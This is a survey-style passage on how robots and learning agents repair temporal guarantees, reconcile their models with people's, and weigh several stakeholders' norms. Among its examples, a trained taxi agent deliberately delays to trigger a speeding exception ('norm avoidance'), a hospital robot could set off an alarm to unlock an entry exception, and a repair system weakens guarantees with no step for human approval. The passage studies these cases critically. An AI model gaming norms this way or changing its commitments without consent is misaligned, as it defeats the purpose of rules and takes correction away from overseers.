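Some guarantees can be repaired just by loosening a deadline. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, April 2026) gives the example of a lift that should arrive within 30 seconds of a call. If its main motor fails and a slower one takes over, it may need up to 60 seconds.

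Their program starts from a model of the current system and a formula with a time limit. A model checker tests whether every possible behaviour of the model satisfies the formula. If it finds a counterexample, the program relaxes the limit just enough for that behaviour to satisfy the formula, then checks the whole model again. It stops when every behaviour satisfies the formula or when no relaxation of that limit could help. Andrew and colleagues prove that when the program changes the end of the time interval, the resulting limit is the strictest that works.

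They tried it on a model of a robot that leaves its base to look for food and should return within 3 time units. The program first reported that no limit would work, because the modelled robot could search forever. The fault was in the model, which had no battery. After the researchers added one that sends the robot home when it runs low, the program extended the limit to 20 in four rounds. The nurse's complaint about the slow clock was similar, because the right correction did not change the norm.

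In eight collections of real requirements, for systems such as drones and a ventilator, 124 of 419 requirements had a time limit that the program could relax. One is that the ventilator must keep running for 120 minutes after a power failure. Andrew and colleagues imagine a degraded ventilator that runs for only 90. Because the 120 minutes are a regulatory requirement, engineers can use the 90-minute figure to see how far the device falls short, but not to justify the shortfall. The program is for engineers at the design stage, who choose which limit to relax and can decide what to do about the result.

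### Whether a weaker guarantee needs consent

The case for letting RepairRL act alone is strongest in an emergency. When high water and methane coincide, the pump has to be on or off at the next step, and no answer from a person can make both guarantees achievable. Waiting for an answer also has consequences, as the agent with the original shield showed.

But this justifies only acting at once, not making the change permanent. The designers of the mine controller could state in advance that the methane rule outranks the water rule. The program could then follow that ranking as soon as the conflict arises and treat the exception as temporary until someone approves it. Designers could also mark some guarantees as off limits to automatic repair. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) does this for some assumptions, which it classes as "hard"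 and never modifies.

RepairRL produces a readable record of each repair, which lists the broken assumption and the guarantees removed. People can therefore learn about a repair afterwards, but the system has no step at which they can reject it.

Consent seems unnecessary when the program only weakens an assumption and every guarantee survives, since nobody loses anything they were promised. It matters when a guarantee becomes weaker, especially when several repairs are possible and each would disappoint different people. It also matters when a robot adds an assumption, as Boteanu's does, because its guarantees then hold in fewer situations. A separate question is who has the authority to approve a weakening, since the operator of a mine and the people working in it may not accept the same risks.

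Whoever decides will need to see what the repair would do. An experiment from May 2026 gives some indirect evidence that a concrete case helps. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, asked a language model 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. A program checked each answer against 64 safety requirements written in logic. After a wrong answer, the model had up to five further attempts, with different feedback in each version of the experiment:

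| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a concrete counterexample | 98.5% |

The model was repairing its answers, not the requirements, which contained no temporal operators. A person also may not use a counterexample as a language model does. Still, the gap between the last two rows is large, and the nurse's situation suggests why it might also appear in dialogue with a person. "Will rest hours end?" would probably get a yes, but "If an alarm sounds at two and rest hours end at three, I may not go in until three. Is that all right?" would almost certainly get a no.

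## Reconciling the agent's rules with the person's

When the hospital robot waits in the corridor during an alarm, it may be wrong, or it may have information the nurse lacks, for example that the alarm is a test. Model reconciliation methods remove the differences between an agent's model and a person's model that make the agent's decision look wrong. Most treat the agent as right and change only the person's model, but a few newer ones also let the person change the agent's model.

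### Changing the person's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. To carry a block across a room, its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the tucking would expect the same plan without that step.

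A model here consists of the starting state, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The robot searches for small changes to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the lowest-cost plan in that model. In the example, it needs to add only one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm. Every change must bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so the robot can add only what its own model contains and remove only what it lacks.

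The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they find out that moving also requires crouching, but not that tucking makes the robot crouch, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation that covers both points keeps working whatever else they learn. Searching for explanations is slow. In one block-stacking problem, finding the shortest one took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

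Suppose the hospital robot treated the two versions of the rest rule as models. Its own version has no exception, and the nurse's has one for alarms. The robot would then explain its decision by telling the nurse that the exception doesn't exist. This helps if the nurse has misremembered the hospital's policy, but not if the robot failed to learn the exception. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists the usual assumptions of model reconciliation, and the first is that the agent's model is the ground truth. That assumption is hard to justify for a learned norm, which the agent may have learned incorrectly. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might negotiate "to update the robot's model", but their method has no step for this.

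The original method also assumes that the robot has a copy of the person's model. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) replaces this assumption with a dialogue. In its example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The person thinks that the robot can stack b on a immediately. The robot answers that it must be holding b first, and then that it can't pick b up while something is on top of it. The person now agrees with the robot's four-step plan, but their model still contains a mistake about taking one block off another. Neither side notices the mistake because the person's best plan now also has four steps. The nurse and the hospital robot could likewise agree about every quiet afternoon without noticing that their rules differ.

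### A dialogue with arguments on both sides

In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) let the person argue back. In their framework, DR-Arg, the agent and the person each have a knowledge base, a finite set of formulas in ordinary propositional logic. The person's knowledge base holds what they think the agent knows, not what they believe themselves. An argument is a consistent set of premises that proves a claim, all of them needed for the proof. A counterargument is an argument whose premises contradict those of another.

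| Move | Who can make it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The person | Asks for an argument for a claim |
| Support | The agent | Gives an argument for that claim |
| Refute | Either | Gives a new counterargument |
| Understand | Either | Acknowledges the other side, when no other move is possible |

The dialogue ends when the person makes the "understand" move, which doesn't imply agreement. It always ends, because neither side can repeat an argument and both knowledge bases are finite.

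The paper's example has nine moves and uses bare letters. The letters can be given a hospital reading:

- a: it is rest hours
- b: there are patients in the ward
- c: the robot should stay out
- d: the alarm is a test
- e: there is an emergency
- f: the schedule lists a test for now
- g: the hospital bans alarm tests during rest hours

The dialogue then goes as follows:

1. The nurse queries c, asking why the robot should stay out.
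2. The robot supports c with a, b and a ∧ b → c. It is rest hours, there are patients in the ward, and in that case it should stay out.
3. The nurse refutes c with e and e → ¬c. There is an emergency, so the robot should not stay out.
4. The robot refutes e with d and d → ¬e. The alarm is a test, so there is no emergency.
5. The nurse queries d, asking why the robot thinks it is a test.
6. The robot supports d with f and f → d. The schedule lists a test.
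7. The nurse refutes f with g, a and g ∧ a → ¬f. The hospital bans tests during rest hours, and the robot itself said that it is rest hours, so the schedule can't list one.
8. The robot makes the "understand" move.
9. The nurse does the same, and the dialogue ends.

The robot has no reply to the nurse's last argument, and its decision rests on the premise that this argument attacks.

### Why every finished dialogue succeeds

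Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that the person's knowledge base entails every claim they queried once it has taken in enough of the agent's arguments. If the new premises contradict the person's original formulas, the update removes as little as possible, and only from those formulas.

In the example, the update adds all three of the robot's supporting and refuting arguments, starting with the latest. The nurse's knowledge base loses e (the emergency) and g ∧ a → ¬f (the step from the ban to the empty schedule), and now entails that the robot should stay out. The nurse's unanswered objection has disappeared, although nothing in the dialogue showed it was wrong.

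This is because the person can only query claims that the agent's knowledge base entails, so the agent always has an argument for them. Adding that argument to the person's knowledge base makes it entail the claim too. The proof does not depend on the person's arguments. In the example, the robot's first reply guarantees success on the nurse's opening question, and further objections from the nurse would not have changed the result, even if the robot could not answer them. The robot's knowledge base never changes, so the robot would make the same decision for the same reasons at the next alarm.

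This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the updated formulas represent the nurse's understanding of the robot. The nurse can understand a mistaken robot without agreeing with it, and knowing which schedule misled the robot puts the nurse in a good position to correct it. But DR-Arg has no move for correcting the robot. The robot also can't query the nurse, so it can't ask how the nurse knows about the ban. Vasileiou and colleagues leave relaxing that restriction to future work. They contrast DR-Arg with a persuasion dialogue on the same topic, which ends with the agent failing to persuade the person.

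### How DR-Arg performed in tests

To measure understanding, Vasileiou and colleagues score how similar the two knowledge bases are. The score averages two overlaps, each equal to twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items on both sides. The first overlap counts formulas, and the second counts the simple statements, such as c or ¬e, that each side entails. Before the dialogue, the nurse and the robot share nothing, so the score is 0. Afterwards it is

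½ · (2 · 7)/(9 + 7) + ½ · (2 · 6)/(7 + 6) ≈ 0.90.

The paper reports a score of 0.50 for a single explanation, in which the robot gives only its argument for c and the nurse gives up e. The formula gives about 0.56; the paper's count leaves out ¬e, which the nurse's remaining formulas entail. The gap is still large, but the score counts resemblance to the agent as understanding. The single explanation scores lower partly because the nurse still believes that no test is on the schedule, and that belief may be true.

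In a computational experiment, programs played both roles, with randomly generated knowledge bases of 200 to 800,000 formulas and four levels of conflict. DR-Arg increased similarity more than a single explanation did in 62 of the 64 settings. In the largest setting with the most conflict, DR-Arg increased it by 67.6% and a single explanation by 37.8%. That dialogue took 556 moves, far more than a person would tolerate. The measure favours DR-Arg, because single explanations are meant to convey as little as necessary.

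The study with people is more informative. Its 97 participants had to find out why a household robot called Roomie was offline. One group read a single explanation, while the other could choose from four prepared questions and stop at any time. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about the causes and rated their satisfaction.

| Group | Participants | Correct answers (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
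|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| DR-Arg, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| DR-Arg, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| DR-Arg, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would have produced one correct answer on average. The group with the single explanation did much worse than that, which suggests that the explanation was misleading or left out most of what the questions covered. Outscoring that group is therefore weak evidence that argument itself helps. Participants also decided how many questions to ask, so the more attentive ones may have asked more. Roomie was right about everything and participants could not raise their own objections, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when the agent is wrong.

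### When the agent's model can change

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either the robot or the person starts out right. A dialogue begins when the person interrupts the robot or does something it didn't predict. A language model then works out from the person's words which of them is missing a fact, and what the fact is. The robot either adds the fact to its planning model or tells the person and asks them to repeat it back.

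The paper proposes a study in which a person and a robot host a dinner party, but reports no results. Each starts with facts that are correct but incomplete, so the right model is everything that either of them knows. Pooling works for facts that don't conflict, but it would fail for the two hospital rules, because a robot that obeys both the plain rest rule and the version with the exception must still stay out during alarms. When one rule is a weaker form of another, pooling them always gives the stricter one, so the robot would never gain an exception by pooling.

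Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, have a working system on a wheelchair with a robotic arm, for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, the system checks its models in a fixed order:

1. Does it know this kind of object?
2. Is the action in fact possible right now?
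3. Has it located the object in the room?
4. Is a precondition unmet, or did it never learn the action?

The user can then contradict the explanation. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, and the user replies that it is closed, the system changes its world model to match. For an object that the robot hasn't located, the system first searches the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. It accepts the user's claim only if this doesn't help. Users can't teach the system new kinds of objects or actions, and Besch and colleagues leave disagreements about goals to future work.

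The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained every case of a missing object and 79% of the cases with an unmet precondition, and 78% of its suggestions for finding objects were right. Some errors came from the robot's vocabulary, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas". The language model sometimes mistook this for a bag. Adding a small dictionary raised the score for unmet preconditions from 79% to 92%. These tests didn't measure how often users are right when they overrule the robot, and the researchers gave the commands themselves in the trial on the physical robot.

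### Three meanings of "because it is raining"

A system that accepts corrections has to work out what the person is correcting. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues design a dialogue for this in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (2025). Their agent helps someone keep up habits such as exercise. In one example, it recommends a run and the user replies, "I don't want to go running because it is raining."

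The agent reasons in default logic, whose rules state what normally follows. If a rule's condition holds and nothing contradicts its conclusion, the agent assumes the conclusion. In the example, the agent is certain that it isn't raining and that the user wants only one workout. One rule leads to a run and another to the rowing machine. Only one can apply, which gives two possible outcomes, and the agent picks the run because the user generally prefers running.

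The user's objection could mean at least three things, which would lead to different advice on a rainy day when the rowing machine is broken:

| What the user may mean | What the agent should change | Advice with the rowing machine broken |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't noticed the rain | The stored fact about the weather | A run, if the agent misses the rain again |
| The user never runs in the rain | The rules, by adding an exception for rain | No run |
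| The user would rather row when it rains | The preference between the two outcomes | A run |

An earlier paper, Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents* (2024), lists ten kinds of misalignment with an update for each, but assumes that the agent already knows which kind it is facing. The 2025 dialogue is meant to find out:

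1. The agent states the goal, the recommended action and the relevant circumstances.
2. The user picks the part that is wrong.
3. If the agent is certain of that part, it shows the stored information behind it, and the user removes whatever is false. Otherwise, the agent asks what the user wants instead.
4. If one of the possible outcomes contains what the user wants, the agent shows which preference ruled it out, and the user can change that preference.
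5. If no outcome contains it, the agent looks for a rule that would suggest it. If there is none, the agent asks when a new rule should apply and how it should rank. If there is one, the agent shows what kept it from applying.

A user who picks "it is not raining" at step 2 corrects the fact at step 3, as intended. A missing exception is harder to add. Suppose the agent knows it is raining but has no rule that connects rain with running. Whether the user asks for the rowing machine or for anything except a run, an outcome without a run is already possible, so the agent goes to preferences at step 4 and never asks about a new rule. If the user then reverses the preference, the agent will recommend rowing on dry days too. The agent would do better to ask first whether the user would run if it were dry.

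Wolff and colleagues haven't tested the dialogue with people. They also leave to future work protecting some knowledge from changes by the user and separating temporary exceptions from permanent ones, both of which matter a great deal for norms. The 2024 paper shows why the second is necessary. When a user is too sick to exercise, the update that rules out exercise may also delete the goal of exercising once a day, and nothing restores the goal when the user recovers.

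### Which of these models contain norms

Unlike the other systems, SocialBot has a model that consists of a person's norms. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* describes how SocialBot decides what it can share about someone. If a user called Karli forbids it to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, it treats the permission as an exception to the ban. Similarly, the nurse could add the alarm exception just by saying, "You may enter when there is an alarm," which would not work with the Tufts shopping robot.

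However, a later ban cancels any earlier permission that it fully covers. If the nurse reminded the robot a week later not to enter during rest hours, the reminder would cancel the exception. In SocialBot, the person wins as reliably as the agent does in DR-Arg. This makes sense for Karli's own records, but less so for a ward where the patients also have a stake in the rule.

| System | Whose model changes | What the models contain | Status |
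|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | The person's | Facts, goals, actions and their costs | Implemented, tested with simulated people |
| Dung and Son | The person's | Facts, goals and actions | Implemented, tested with simulated people |
| DR-Arg | The person's | Any propositional formulas | Implemented, tested in simulation and with 97 people |
| Moorman and colleagues | Both | Facts about the task, abilities and preferences | Design with a proposed study |
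| Besch and colleagues | Both | Objects, their states and possible actions | Implemented, no user study |
| Wolff and colleagues | The agent's | Facts, goals, habits and preferences | Untested proposal |
| SocialBot | The agent's | A person's norms | Implemented, tested on synthetic data |

DR-Arg can express "if it is rest hours, stay out", but it has no temporal operators, so it can't express a duty to enter eventually. The Tufts robot of Kasenberg and colleagues has temporal-logic norms but doesn't model the person's norms. None of these systems compares two sets of temporal-logic norms.

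### Deciding which side should change

A two-way version for temporal logic would first have to locate the disagreement. Planning models can be compared fact by fact, but two formulas can look different and mean the same thing. The robot would instead need to find a trace that one rule set accepts and the other rejects, which a program like Roy and Huang's can search for. If there is no such trace, the dispute must be about the facts or the priorities. The robot would also need an estimate of the nurse's rules, since few people could state their own. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, a 2025 paper on argumentation dialogues, estimates how likely a person is to believe a given formula from the arguments exchanged so far.

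The next step depends on the kind of disagreement. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation. Different claims also need different evidence. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026), which draws lessons from earlier work on social robots, points out that a person's word can establish a preference, while the state of a door calls for a recent sensor reading. So if the nurse says rest hours are over, the robot should check its clock before it changes any rule.

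The side that gives in first should not be the one whose rules change, because a nurse who stops arguing may only be deferring to the agent. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what participants remembered, and 46% of those who attributed the discrepancy to the robot still followed its recommendation.

The robot has a better test for a learned norm, because the norm is an estimate of what people in that hospital expect and the nurse's statement is direct evidence of that. The robot can check both versions of the rule against its stored demonstrations. If the demonstrations show staff staying out during alarms, the nurse disagrees with colleagues as well as with the robot, and someone has to settle that. If both versions fit, as they do here, the robot's version is only shorter and stricter, so the robot should change its rule. This reasoning doesn't apply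 to a norm that the hospital wrote down, so the robot would have to record where each norm came from.

The dialogue would also need moves that DR-Arg lacks. The robot should be able to ask the nurse for reasons, and if it can't answer an objection to its premise, it should at least stop treating that premise as settled. The dialogue should be able to end with both sides unchanged and the disagreement on record because, as Mirsky and colleagues note, people may legitimately rank values differently.

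Even then, fitting the demonstrations isn't enough reason to accept a rule. A visitor might tell the robot that it may enter during rest hours whenever a visitor asks. If no visitor asked while the robot was learning, this rule fits the demonstrations as well as the nurse's rule does. To accept the nurse's rule and refuse the visitor's, the robot needs information about who is entitled to change the norm.

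## Weighing the norms of several stakeholders: the Jiminy architecture

Suppose a patient wants the hospital robot to stay out during rest hours, a nurse wants it to come in for alarms, and a visitor wants it to come in on request. Each may know exactly what they want, so showing them more examples won't produce an agreement, but the robot must still either enter or stay out when an alarm sounds during rest hours.

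Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose an architecture for such cases. Nobody can consult every stakeholder on every decision, so an avatar inside the machine represents each one. The avatars supply norms, a program builds arguments from them, and a second procedure determines which arguments can be accepted together. The norms are "if … then" rules without temporal operators.

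### Three ways to attack an argument

In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. Each norm carries labels for the values it serves, and the norms produce three arguments about what to do. Two more arguments concern the facts and how they count:

| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
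|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | This is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and then it should not tell the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | The law | A minor who smokes marijuana acts illegally, so the house should tell the police | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | The house should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy |
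| D | Teenager | Smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal | None |
| E | Sensors | The smoking is recreational | None |

One argument can attack another in three ways:

- A rebuttal attacks the conclusion. A and B rebut each other, because one is against calling the police and the other is for it.
- An undermining attack targets a premise. D assumes a medical purpose, and E denies it.
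- An undercutting attack targets the use of a rule. D accepts that the teenager is smoking, but denies that the rule leading from smoking to illegality applies.

The nurse's objections to the hospital robot fit the same scheme. "Your clock is slow" undermines the robot's argument for staying out, and "not when there's an alarm" undercuts it. "Answering an alarm matters more" rebuts it, but needs a priority to succeed.

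### Two acceptable sets

An argumentation framework is a graph with arguments as its nodes and attacks as its arrows. In the smart home, A and B attack each other, B and C attack each other, D attacks B, and E attacks D.

A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members, which means that it attacks everything that attacks them. Liao and colleagues look for acceptable sets that are as large as possible, known as preferred extensions:

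1. Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every such set.
2. E attacks D, and nothing defends D, so D is out.
3. B's other attackers are A and C, and B attacks both of them. So {B, E} is acceptable.
4. A and C don't attack each other, and both attack B. So {A, C, E} is acceptable too.

The first set has the house call the police and the second doesn't, so the attacks alone don't settle the matter. They would settle it if the sensors had no evidence about the purpose, because without E nothing attacks D, B drops out, and only {A, C, D} remains. The teenager would then keep the police away without anyone having to compare values.

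The example treats each argument as a single block. Telling the parents is part of argument A, so {B, E} leaves it out even though nobody objects to it. Splitting A in two would solve this.

### How the ranking of values decides

To choose between the two sets, Liao and colleagues rank the values in this order: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They then consider two principles for comparing sets of values:

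- Under the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has a value that ranks at least as high.
- Under the elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains some value that ranks no higher than any value in the first.

When the values form a single ranked list, as they do here, the democratic principle amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle to comparing the lowest.

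| Principle | {B, E}: call the police | {A, C, E}: don't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Highest value: legality | Highest value: responsibility | The house calls the police |
| Elitist | Lowest value: health | Lowest value: health | Tie |

The democratic principle is oddly named, because it doesn't count stakeholders or values. Here, two stakeholders with five values between them lose to one stakeholder with two. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would not call the police.

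The outcome depends on the labels as much as on the ranking. If the parents removed "health" from their norm about bad behaviour, the lowest value on their side would be "good to consumers", and they would win under the elitist principle. If the manufacturer added its separate norm about obeying the law, labelled "legality", to argument C, the democratic principle would produce a tie. Stakeholders therefore have a reason to choose their labels tactically. Liao and colleagues also worry that whoever submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

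The Jiminy architecture takes the ranking as given, and certification authorities are expected to supply it. A parent who asks why the police came can learn which norms led to argument B, which attacks removed the other arguments, and which principle was used to select the set. But the architecture has no step in which the parent's objection changes a norm or the ranking.

### Ranking the stakeholders last

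The later version does without a fixed ranking of values, since the stakeholders may never agree on one. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, use the example of a smart speaker that picks up signs of a grave danger to society. The speaker's stakeholders have these norms:

- The law: the speaker should comply with the law, and a company that does business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
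- The user: a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy, and a device that learns of a grave danger should report it.
- The manufacturer: a device that detects such a danger should collect data without asking permission, and being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The program looks for conflicts between duties at up to four levels, and can stop at the first level without any:

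| Level | What the program examines | What the speaker should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's arguments separately | Comply with the law, protect privacy, or collect data |
| 2 | Everyone's arguments in one graph | Collect data and report, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Everyone's norms pooled, so one argument can use norms from several stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report; or collect data and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
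| 4 | The same, with rules about which stakeholder takes precedence | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

Pooling the norms adds a conflict here. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about business in Norway together produce a new argument for complying with the GDPR, which conflicts with collecting data without permission. Pooling can also remove conflicts. In a variant, the law replaces its GDPR norm with one that permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. This permission applies only once the manufacturer's norm has established that the company does business there. It then removes every conflict at level 3, and the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger.

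The precedence rules at level 4 depend on the situation. The law takes precedence over the manufacturer when a device collects data. The law also takes precedence over the user when there is a danger, but otherwise the user does. The duty to report came from the user, and only the user's privacy norm conflicted with it.

A tie can remain after all four levels, in which case the program might leave the choice to the agent. Each level increases the number of candidate sets exponentially, so Liao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should start at level 1 and go as far as its deadline allows. In an extended abstract of the same work, Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain that they don't settle every conflict before deployment because stakeholders can change during a system's lifetime, and the program can add or remove them.

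The 2023 version treats permissions as exceptions, so an argument for a permission always defeats an argument for a contrary duty, whoever supplied the permission. In the hospital, this works well for the nurse's permission, "the robot may enter when there is an alarm", which would defeat the patient's ban. But the visitor's permission, "the robot may enter when a visitor asks", would defeat the ban too. Level 4 can't fix this problem, because precedence between stakeholders only reorders arguments of the same kind, such as two duties. The hospital would have to decide beforehand whose permissions to admit.

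### Training a taxi under advisers

A Jiminy program applies argumentation to each decision as it comes up, and it can't learn from the outcome. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) moves the argumentation into training. In its system, π-NoCCHIO, after the agent acts, a judge made up of stakeholder avatars examines the resulting state and reports any violations.

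Each norm has its own graph, in which the norm is one of the arguments. For example, the taxi company's avatar attacks the norm "don't stop on the road" with "this is a taxi", since taxis have to let people in and out. If nothing attacks that exception, it defeats the norm, and stopping is not a violation. But the law's avatar can attack the exception with "there is a parking spot nearby", which reinstates the norm. The company's own avatar attacks the exception when the taxi is off duty.

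If the arguments leave a norm undecided, the judge consults a ranking of the avatars. If the ranking doesn't settle the matter either, the judge records no violation. The robot could therefore enter if a dispute about the hospital's rest rule remained unresolved.

The agent learns two estimates for every action, one of future violations and one of future reward. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose a customer is waiting for a taxi in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and there is a parking spot nearby. Stopping on the road has a reward of 100 and driving to the spot at 70 km/h has a reward of 80, but each involves a violation. Driving there at 50 km/h has a reward of 60 and at 30 km/h a reward of 40, both without a violation, so the taxi drives there at 50.

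Alcaraz tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with two avatars and three norms, which prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. Each agent trained for two million steps.

| Version | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | Reward of 77, where 79 was the most possible without a violation |
| Taxi-B | No cost for time spent without a passenger | Reward of 140.5, the maximum, with no violations |
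| Taxi-C | An operator sometimes enforced the speeding norm despite an exception | The agent obeyed when the norm was enforced |
| Taxi-D | A tempting shortcut across the pavement | An agent allowed one violation took the shortcut, and a strict agent didn't |

The missing two points in Taxi-A come from the agent's coarse representation of time, which made it step back while it waited for the taxi's service to begin. The results are good, but the world is tiny, and the norms and avatars were designed for the test rather than supplied by a real taxi company or police force.

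The training also makes the agent harder to correct. After training, an operator can switch an existing norm on or off, unless the designer has protected it. The operator can't add or reword a norm, because the agent has never trained with the new version. Adding the nurse's alarm exception would mean training the robot again.

### Exceptions that the agent brings about itself

The agent got its perfect score in Taxi-B by waiting until evening instead of hurrying to its passenger. A taxi with a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi is allowed to speed.

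Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent follows the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately creating the conditions for an exception. Some people did the same during the COVID-19 lockdowns, adopting dogs partly because dog owners were allowed outside.

Not every use of an exception is avoidance. A car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the only road, but it should take another route if there is one. An agent can also trigger an exception as a side effect of something worth doing. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a household shares energy with its neighbours, and the resulting shortage allows it to buy more from the grid.

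The proposed remedy holds an agent responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. The agent then avoids breaking norms it has defeated almost as strictly as it avoids real violations. Alcaraz compared three versions of this method on six small test cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, while the three versions behaved correctly in four, five and six. The cases and the methods use the same definition of avoidance, so the results show that the most elaborate version implements that definition, not that it would catch avoidance in a hospital.

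Avoidance matters for disputes because every exception that a person adds is another condition the agent might bring about. Suppose the hospital robot has five late water jugs and is able to set off an alarm, perhaps by bumping a fire door. It also has a duty to answer alarms. Compare the nurse's two remedies, with the rest norm ranked above the water norm in a strict order:

| Plan | With the alarm exception | With the alarm duty ranked above the rest norm |
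|---|---|---|
| Wait | Five late jugs | Five late jugs |
| Set off an alarm, enter and deliver the water | No violations | One entry during rest hours |

With the exception, the robot does best by setting off the alarm, whereas with the change of priority it waits, because entering still breaks the rest norm. The exception is the smaller edit to the formula but is riskier in this respect. The nurse could limit it to alarms that the robot didn't cause, provided the labelling function distinguishes them from the others.

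### Whether temporal logic can express permissions

This problem would affect a temporal-logic rule in the same way, since G((rest ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬enter) contains the same exception. But there is an older argument that norms shouldn't be temporal-logic formulas at all. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, bases it on an invented privacy act with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
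2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it makes up for the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses having collected it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed.

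Governatori translates the act into LTL by writing a prohibition of p as G¬p. If a permission is the absence of a prohibition, then permission to do p is ¬G¬p, which is the same as F p. A new operator, ⊗, expresses compensation. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds then or later. In the company's trace, "personal" and "medical" are true at one step, "destroy" is true at the next, and "order" is never true.

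| Formula | Intended meaning | Why the trace satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | Without an order, don't collect personal information, or else destroy it | The company destroyed it |
| order → F personal | An order gives permission to collect personal information | There was no order |
| G¬personal → G¬medical | If personal information is off limits, so is medical information | The company did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false |
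| F personal → F medical | Permission for personal information brings permission for medical information | The company collected both |

All four formulas are true, so the company appears to have complied. The fault is in F personal, which is supposed to mean "may collect" but only means "does collect at some point". The company makes the formula for its own permission true by collecting the information illegally.

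Defeasible norms, which other norms can defeat, avoid this mistake. In Jiminy and π-NoCCHIO, a permission is an argument that needs grounds, and doing something is not a ground for being allowed to do it. Without a court order, no exception applies, so π-NoCCHIO's judge would record the medical collection as a violation. Jiminy also handles duties that arise after a violation. It ranks facts above duties, so once the company has the data, Jiminy's advice no longer includes the duty not to collect it and can include a duty to destroy it instead.

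These systems mainly lack temporal operators such as "until" and "eventually". Without them, π-NoCCHIO's judge would record the illegal collection when it happened and could not excuse it one step later. A graph of arguments may also leave two acceptable sets, whereas an LTL formula gives a single verdict on each trace. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees about the agent's behaviour to future work.

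Defenders of temporal logic can answer, as Alechina does, that F p is a bad translation of "p is permitted". The act can be written without any formula for permission:

- G(personal → order)
- G(medical → order)
- G((personal ∧ ¬order) → (¬access U destroy))

The company's trace breaks the first two and satisfies the third, which matches the lawyers' verdict that the company made up for one offence but not the other. An agent that counts violations, like the Tufts shopping robot, can carry on after breaking a formula. Governatori concedes that the paradox defeats one particular translation, not LTL itself, and that it also arises in standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation.

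Governatori's remaining complaint is that a person has to do the legal reasoning before writing such formulas. The second formula replaces "unless they have permission to collect personal information" with "unless there is a court order". If a new law also let people consent to the collection of their personal information, someone would have to remember to change the medical formula as well.

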